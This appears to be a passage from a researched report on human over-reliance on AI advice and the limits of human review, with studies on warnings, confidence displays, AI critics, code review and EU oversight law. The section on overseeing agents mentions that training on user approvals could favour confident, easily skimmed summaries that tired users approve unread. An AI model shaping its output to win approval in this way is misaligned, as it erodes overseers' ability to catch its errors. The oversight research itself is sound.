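Warnings appeared clearly successful in the first two experiments. People who were warned made about half as many errors on the samples where the AI was wrong, and hardly any more errors where it was right. The wording of the warning may matter too. People who read that 80 percent of the advice was correct made errors on 20 percent of the samples where the AI was wrong. That rate falls between those of the other two groups in the first experiment, but the difference from the "20 percent wrong" group could be due to chance.

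The third experiment repeated the second with new participants, and the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. People who worked without AI made errors on only 4 percent of the samples that the AI got wrong. Across the two experiments that used the same message, the error rate averaged 24 percent with the warning and 32 percent without it. These averages probably give a better estimate of the warning's effect than either experiment alone.

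After the 60 samples, the researchers switched the AI off and asked people to classify 25 more. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning misclassified 24 percent of the samples with the mix it had always mislabelled. Those who had been warned misclassified 15 percent, and those who had never had AI misclassified 6 percent. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning stopped people from picking up the AI's bias. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

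Participants knew the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80 percent of the people who had used it said they had noticed errors, and they put its error rate at about 20 percent, close to the true rate of 17 percent. They still followed about a third of its wrong advice. People can learn from a warning roughly how often to expect a mistake, but they also need to recognise which advice is wrong.

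Chatbots often carry a permanent warning of this kind. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested one on 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from an American law-school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random. The researchers added the warning to the advice, highlighted the uncertain words, gave guidance without a direct answer, or left the advice unchanged.

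All participants made a decision before seeing the advice, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so the experiment measured what each remedy added to that. The remedies generally made people rely less on bad advice, but also less on good advice. Only the disclaimer helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions.

### Stating how good the system is

People might judge advice better if they knew the adviser's record. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts from a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could switch to it.

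The researchers selected the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five. They told half the participants how many it had got right. Each of the six groups had at least 89 people.

| AI's accuracy | Switched to its guess (not told / told) | Change from own first accuracy (not told / told) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 14% | −5 points / +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% / 17% | −2 points / +2 points |
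| 60% | 25% / 23% | +10 points / +10 points |

On average, people expected the AI to be right about 60 percent of the time. This explains why they relied too much on the poor advisers until they learned how accurate those advisers were, and why learning the best adviser's accuracy made no detectable difference.

The evidence that disclosure helped people find the liars is weaker. With the worst adviser, people who knew its accuracy finished with 25 percent of their answers right, and those who did not finished with 26 percent. The apparent recovery arises because the uninformed group started at about 31 percent and the informed group at about 25. Chance could explain that gap, but a group that starts higher also has more right answers to lose.

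Even the informed participants relied too much on the worst adviser. If an AI picks the right person out of three only 20 percent of the time, each of the other two is right 40 percent of the time on average. Someone who has no idea of the answer should therefore choose one of the other two, yet participants who were told the 20 percent figure still switched to the AI's guess on 14 percent of the transcripts.

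A published accuracy figure can also go out of date, as the heart-sound system's did when it started to fail.

People might learn more from a description of a system's weaknesses than from a single number. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 British adults 15 predictions from a model that detects skin cancer. Each prediction came with a score for the likelihood of cancer, a reliability score and a heat map. Beforehand, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones, both or neither.

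The researchers compared people's trust ratings with the model's actual performance on the cases they saw. Information about limitations had small and inconsistent effects, and people's trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases. The set of cases a person saw explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well trust matched performance during the task, and the introduction explained about another 3 percent. The researchers did not ask people to accept or reject advice, so the study can't show whether learning about the limitations changed over-reliance or under-reliance.

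### Showing the model's confidence

A confidence rating for each answer could help people decide which answers to check, which an overall accuracy figure can't do. The ratings are useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90 percent confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 60 percent confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right. A reader who checks only the less confident half can find 20 of the 25 mistakes. A model that assigned 75 percent confidence to every answer would also be calibrated, because 75 are right, but its ratings would not help the reader choose which answers to check.

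Readers also need to know how confident a model is in its answer. A language model may give an answer only a 60 percent chance of being correct but support it with a fluent paragraph that makes it sound certain. According to *Who Does What?*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that explanations lead users to overestimate how accurate a model's responses are.

Just showing people the AI's confidence has done little in experiments so far. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure, and they did not do detectably better than participants who saw only an explanation. Raees and Papangelis also list showing the AI's uncertainty as having no effect.

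In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words had the least effect of the three remedies and lowered people's opinion of the advice. One problem is that the highlighting reflects uncertainty about the next word rather than about the meaning. A model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities even when it assigns a high probability to the fact it is stating.

Expressing uncertainty in plain words may work better. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrasing. If a model hedged every answer, the hedges would not help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and people might reject more of the right ones.

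### A traffic light for doctors

In a trial reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) combined a statement of the model's general accuracy with a confidence signal for each case. An earlier trial by the same team in Pakistan had found that flawed advice from ChatGPT lowered the scores of doctors trained to use AI. The new trial recruited 72 doctors with such training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For three of the cases, the advice contained serious errors that the researchers had planted.

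Half of the doctors saw the advice alone. The others also saw a behavioural nudge, a cue that steers people's attention but leaves them free to decide. The register ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes how it works:

1. A line at the top of the advice panel states ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests.
2. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the advice for that case.
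3. Software averages the three ratings and shows a coloured light. Red means that the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange means that it is higher but below 100 percent, and green means 100 percent.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85 percent and the three models gave ratings of 90, 80 and 70, the average would be 80 and the light would be red. A doctor would then know to examine that advice closely.

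Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the loss that planted errors caused in the team's earlier trial, though the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT.

The score covers both the three cases with sound advice and the three with flawed advice, so the 7.6-point gain is net of any loss from the nudge making doctors reject sound advice. But a single score doesn't show how much under-reliance changed. The trial also can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light.

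The light may seem more effective than it is because the researchers planted the errors, which a language model might find easier to detect than its own mistakes. One of the three raters was GPT-5.1, which had also supplied the advice. If all three models are wrong about a disease in the same way, they could give the wrong diagnosis a green light, and a doctor might then check it less than she would have without the signal.

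### Asking instead of telling

An assistant that asks questions leaves the answer to the user, so she has less to accept uncritically. *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes an MIT Media Lab study in which 67 people spent four weeks judging whether news headlines and images were real. They were 21 percent more accurate with a chatbot's help, but by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without the chatbot was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter of them felt they were improving as their performance declined.

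People tended to show better judgement on their own later if the chatbot had asked guiding questions, or had nudged them with gentle arguments when they were going wrong. These approaches sometimes lowered performance during the conversation.

This association may not be causal, because the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already willing to think and who might have done better anyway. The study had few participants and only about 50 checked news items. It also measured how well people judge news on their own, not whether they reject an assistant's mistakes.

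The randomised experiment by Bo and colleagues is better evidence about mistakes. One version of the advice implied an answer without stating it, as a tutor might. People who saw it were better at keeping their own answers when they should, on both the logic questions and the jar task, but they took significantly longer. Like the other remedies tested, it did not generally make people better at deciding when to follow the AI. In some situations, participants also became more confident after choosing wrongly between the AI's answer and their own.

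### AI critics

A critic is an AI system that points out errors in another system's output. In principle this is more useful than a warning, because a person can check one suspicious line faster than a whole answer. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than it did alone.

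A critic can miss wrong answers or flag right ones, and both mistakes matter to the person who reads the criticism. Suppose 10 out of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic flags 8 of them along with 9 of the 90 right ones. Someone who checks only the 17 flagged answers can find most of the errors with about a sixth of the work of checking all 100. But if she rejects all 17 without checking them, she discards 9 right answers along with the 8 wrong ones.

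A critic can also do harm when it misses faults, because people may assume that unflagged answers are correct. Suppose a reviewer would catch 5 of 10 errors on her own. If she checks only the answers flagged by a critic that finds 3, she will catch at most 3. Something like this seems to have happened to the breast-screening readers whose AI left some cancers unmarked.

The traffic-light trial is the best recent evidence that one AI system's opinion of another's advice can help professionals, although its raters gave only a confidence level and did not point to the error. Raees and Papangelis also list second opinions among the measures that helped. A written criticism could do more than a coloured light if it includes something the reader can verify. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes a similar advantage for sources, which encouraged people to rely on right suggestions and discouraged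 them from accepting wrong ones, whereas explanations increased trust in both.

### Comparing the remedies

For hospitals, the traffic light has the most direct support of these measures, because the trial tested doctors and its score counted both kinds of error. A general warning is cheaper but can't be relied on to protect patients by itself. Forcing and hints make more sense where following wrong advice does much more harm than ignoring good advice, and where staff have enough time and skill to reach an answer themselves. Paying people for accuracy also reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments, and hospitals can combine it with any of these measures.

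| Remedy | Effect on wrong advice | Effect on right advice | Cost in time | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Acceptance fell from 64% to 48% in the first experiment | People probably rejected more | A second decision or a short wait | Randomised experiments with conflicting results |
| General warning | Errors fell by 13 points, then by only 3 in a repeat | Little change | Seconds | Two randomised experiments on an easy, invented task |
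| Stating accuracy | People followed poor advisers less | No detectable change with a good adviser | Seconds for the user, more for whoever measures accuracy | One randomised experiment, with no clear gain in final accuracy |
| Describing limitations | Unknown | Unknown | A longer introduction | One randomised study of trust ratings |
| Showing confidence | Usually little or none | Unclear | Little | Several experiments, mostly unfavourable |
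| Accuracy figure and traffic light | Overall score rose by 7.6 points | Included in the same score | A glance at the light | One randomised trial with 72 doctors and planted errors |
| Hints or questions | People kept their own answers more often when they should | People may lose useful advice | Significantly more | One randomised experiment on hints, and an association for questions |
| AI critic | Helps if it finds faults that people would miss | False alarms can make people reject it | Time to investigate each flag | Promising for code, with little direct evidence on everyday decisions |

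## Is a human reviewer a dependable safeguard?

Many organisations guard against a model's mistakes by having a person check its output before anyone acts on it. For example, a doctor may confirm a diagnosis, or a programmer may approve code. The reviewer can correct the model's wrong answers, but she can also overturn its right ones. As the model becomes more accurate, she has fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers that she could overturn.

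### The condition for useful review

Suppose a model is right in a share a of all cases. The reviewer wrongly overrides a share w of its right outputs, and she replaces a share k of its wrong outputs with the right answer. The share of final decisions that are right is then

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)k

The first term counts the right outputs she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong ones she repairs. The model alone would score a, so review improves accuracy only if

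(1 − a)k > aw

If a model is right 90 percent of the time and a reviewer overrides 5 percent of its right outputs, then in 1,000 cases she makes 45 of the 900 right outputs wrong. To improve on the model's accuracy, she must correct more than 45 of the 100 wrong outputs, so k, the share of wrong outputs she corrects, must exceed 0.45.

If a model is right 99 percent of the time, a reviewer who overrides only 1 percent of its correct outputs introduces 9.9 errors per 1,000 cases. The model makes only 10 errors in those cases, so the reviewer must correct more than 99 percent of them to improve accuracy. If she corrected eight of the ten, accuracy would fall slightly, from 99 to 98.8 percent.

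A reviewer who approves everything has a w and a k of zero, and she leaves accuracy exactly where it was.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions. If the model is more accurate than the reviewer, and she accepts its answer whenever they agree, review helps only if she is right more than half the time when she overrules it. The paper also collects seven sets of medical decisions in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. Its counts are detailed enough to calculate w and k.

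| Task | Doctors alone | Model alone | w | k | k needed | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 17% | 29% | 40% | 66% |
| Bleeding risk in bowel videos | 73% | 83% | 16% | 49% | 82% | 78% |
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 20% | 66% | 81% | 77% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 10% | 39% | 42% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 10% | 63% | 41% | 84% |
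| Bowel growths | 77% | 73% | 5% | 42% | 15% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 11% | 86% | 39% | 88% |

In all seven tasks, the final decisions were more accurate than the doctors' first answers. They were more accurate than the model only in the last three, where the doctors' first answers were already slightly more accurate than the model's.

Campagner and his co-authors suggest that a strong model discourages people from correcting it, but their figures don't fit that explanation very well. On the knee scans, radiologists corrected two-thirds of the model's mistakes, a larger share than doctors corrected in two of the tasks where review succeeded. Review failed because the radiologists also overrode a fifth of the model's right answers. When they kept their own answer over the model's, they were right only 46 percent of the time. Five of the seven AI systems were simulated, so the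 table is better evidence of how doctors respond to advice than of how accurate real systems are.

### What the experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a slight correction for small samples. If people without AI average 70 points on a test and the standard deviation is 10, a g of 0.5 means that people with AI average 75.

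On average, people working with AI performed better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

When people were better at the task than the AI, the two together outperformed either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Both patterns appeared in one set of experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI's help 90 percent, so they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. Vaccaro and her co-authors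 suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Their results apply directly to human review because a person made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations they studied.

In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their earlier review in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The agents extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). On the test with a standard deviation of 10, people with AI would score 5.3 points above people alone and 3.5 points below the better performer.

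The second figure is less certain than the first. It comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few studies tested the AI on its own, and those that did may be unusual. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the researchers compare it with whichever scored higher, the people or the AI, and one will score higher by luck even if they are equally good. But the same pattern appeared in two nearly separate sets of studies, which makes it hard to dismiss.

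Results varied too much between studies for either average to predict results at a particular hospital. The update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. It also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, but the 2024 review found that explanations made no detectable difference. Both findings are exploratory, and studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

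Some doctors and investors conclude from this evidence that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct it will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors that makes this argument. They cite the 2024 meta-analysis and a review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. They acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found physicians matching or beating AI. One of them has invested in OpenAI, and another runs a health company, Curai Health.

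Their argument holds only if the hospital is free to use AI alone. Where the law or medical ethics forbids that, the relevant comparison is between people working with AI and people working without it, and people usually do better with it.

### When one mistake costs more than another

The condition for useful review treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong output that gets through costs c times as much as a right output that the reviewer spoils, review is worthwhile when

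c(1 − a)k > aw

If a model is right 99 percent of the time and a reviewer overrides 1 percent of its right outputs, she must catch more than 99 percent of its mistakes to improve overall accuracy. But if a missed mistake does 20 times as much harm as a needless override, she reduces total harm by catching just over 5 percent of them. A reviewer who lowers accuracy can therefore still be useful if she catches some of the most harmful mistakes. That benefit has to be weighed against the time she spends, which grows with the number of outputs she has to check.

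### More code than people can read

Software companies already have more output to review than their staff can read closely. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting pull requests, which are sets of proposed code changes. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 and that a company-wide trend caused the rest of the increase.

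The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The company filled the gap largely with automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

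The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total roughly tripled, so about nine times as many went without human review. In both periods, a person approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Those reviewers may have read the changes carefully, or they may have barely looked.

The drop in human review did not lead to an obvious fall in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which developers submit to undo faulty changes, fell slightly. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers were especially likely to submit a bug fix in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

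Revert rates can miss many problems, because a developer reverts a change only if somebody notices a fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. They don't capture undiscovered security holes, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. When fewer people read the code, they may also notice fewer faults, so the revert rate could stay steady while hidden faults increase. The researchers conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. But if quality did hold up, many of the abandoned reviews had been preventing little harm.

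Review of open-source software shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. For the most heavily automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low in early 2024, before agent tools were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and other contributors.

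*On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source changes that people made together with AI. It found that contributors who did not own the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members of the project, even though one might expect reviewers to be most careful with changes from people who don't know the code well.

### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and asks the user to approve some of them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that this arrangement wears out users, who have to check whether each step is safe while trying to get their own work done. After many routine requests, users may start to approve them without reading, which the paper calls approval fatigue.

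Mitchell and her co-authors build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and so the less able she is to take over when it fails. They add that AI companies may make the problem worse if they treat approvals as a sign of success when training new systems. A tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, and training then favours similar summaries.

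It is plausible that overseeing agents gradually makes people worse at it, but there is little direct evidence. Much of the evidence offered comes from other kinds of automation, programmers' own accounts and a study of brain activity in people writing essays. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. People may also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions while the user tries to keep up, but this difference doesn't show that people can't learn.

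An imperfect reviewer can still be worthwhile if an agent's mistakes take a long time to repair. Suppose an agent asks a user for approval 200 times a day, and one request would cause damage that takes eight hours to repair. Reading each request for half a minute takes 100 minutes. If she also blocks 1 percent of the harmless requests, and each needless block wastes five minutes, she loses about 10 more minutes. Review saves time overall if her chance of stopping the harmful request is above 110 ÷ 480, or about 23 percent, though approval fatigue could easily push her below that.

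If software could narrow the requests to the 20 riskiest, and the harmful one was among them, she would need only a 2 percent chance of stopping it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend something similar, with clear limits on what an agent may do alone, so that people review only the decisions that need human judgement.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

A reviewer who works with several AI systems also has to work out which of them caused a bad result. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, with 26 people who played a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. A game lasted up to seven minutes, so the final score reflected a series of choices.

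Neither adviser was ideal, but the defensive one did more harm. It favoured sending out several aircraft as soon as the enemy arrived, whereas players scored better when they sent aircraft out later and one at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet after a bad game, players often overruled the attack adviser by delaying their attacks and left their defence unchanged.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they inferred the blame from what players changed. An aircraft held back from an attack is available for defence, so some players may have correctly blamed their defence and chosen a poor way to fix it. In either case, they saw that something had gone wrong but changed the wrong thing. The study had only 26 players and one game, so it can't show how common this is in real work.

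### What European law requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, relies on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Article 14 requires that people can oversee these systems effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarize it, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or disregard them. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for evidence. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers should be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

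Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it along with most other rules for high-risk systems. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

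*Article 86* lets people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. They must believe that the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The right covers most of the listed areas.

The start date for Article 86's right to an explanation is less clear. The 2026 regulation does not explicitly postpone it, and the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A person who demands an explanation before then may find the right hard to enforce.

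European data-protection law already gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made solely by automated means. In its 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the case of the refused €10 phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the company has to explain how it actually used the customer's data to reach the result. *EU AI Act Article 86* also covers decisions in which a person took part. Without such a rule, a company could escape the duty to explain by adding a reviewer.

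### Green's criticism of oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that many oversight rules do more harm than good. His 2021 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. A Canadian rule, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI. A Washington State law allows agencies to use facial recognition for some important decisions if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review".

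Green cites research suggesting that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. As a result, Green argues, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers shift the blame for mistakes onto the low-level staff who approve the outputs.

He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify in writing why it is suitable for the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after public review and democratic approval. If an algorithm is untrustworthy or violates basic rights, the agency should not use it even with a human reviewer. He does not want governments to abandon human oversight or stop using algorithms altogether.

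Later evidence partly supports Green's first criticism. Reviewers often fail to improve on a model that is better at the task than they are, but they can do well when they are at least as good at it as the model. A rule that requires a reviewer but doesn't specify a level of skill covers both situations.

An agency could also measure whether its own reviewers help. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest planting known errors in a system's output to see whether people catch them, which would give an estimate of k. Specialists could estimate w by re-examining a sample of the outputs reviewers overrode. The monitoring would need care, because managers could use the results to punish staff, and a reviewer who knows about the planted errors may look only for those.

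### What else a reviewer is for

Supporters of human review can reply that it provides accountability as well as accuracy, since somebody has to answer for a decision that harms a person and a model can't. This is a good reason to name a responsible official, but that official need not be whoever clicks "approve". At UnitedHealth, for example, clinical staff had a target that left them little freedom to disagree with the algorithm, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. It makes more sense to hold responsible the people who chose the algorithm and set the target.

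Reviewers can also handle exceptions. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Green acknowledges that officials need this discretion because fixed rules can't anticipate every person's circumstances. But reviewers may see exceptions where there are none. Discretion improves accuracy only when reviewers find more real exceptions than imaginary ones, and the radiologists who overruled the model on knee scans did not. A reviewer is more likely to improve on the model's prediction if she knows a relevant fact that the model did not have.

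Human review can also protect the person affected by giving her someone to argue with. Green cites research showing that people find algorithmic decisions less fair and trustworthy than human ones, and feel dehumanised when an algorithm evaluates them. A reviewer can help with this by hearing an appeal, but not without reading the file.

An appeal also makes review more likely to improve accuracy, because people tend to contest decisions that look wrong to them. Suppose a bank's model is correct for 90 percent of all applicants but only 60 percent of those who appeal, and the reviewer overrides 5 percent of the correct outputs. To improve accuracy, the reviewer has to override more than 45 percent of the wrong outputs for applicants in general, but only more than 7.5 percent for those who appeal. The applicant may also supply missing information, such as proof that a payment the bank recorded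 as late arrived on time.

Appeals expose only some of a model's mistakes, however. An applicant has to know that a model played a part in the decision and have enough of an explanation to see what to dispute. Applicants also don't appeal when a bank approves a loan it should have refused, so the bank needs another way to find those errors.
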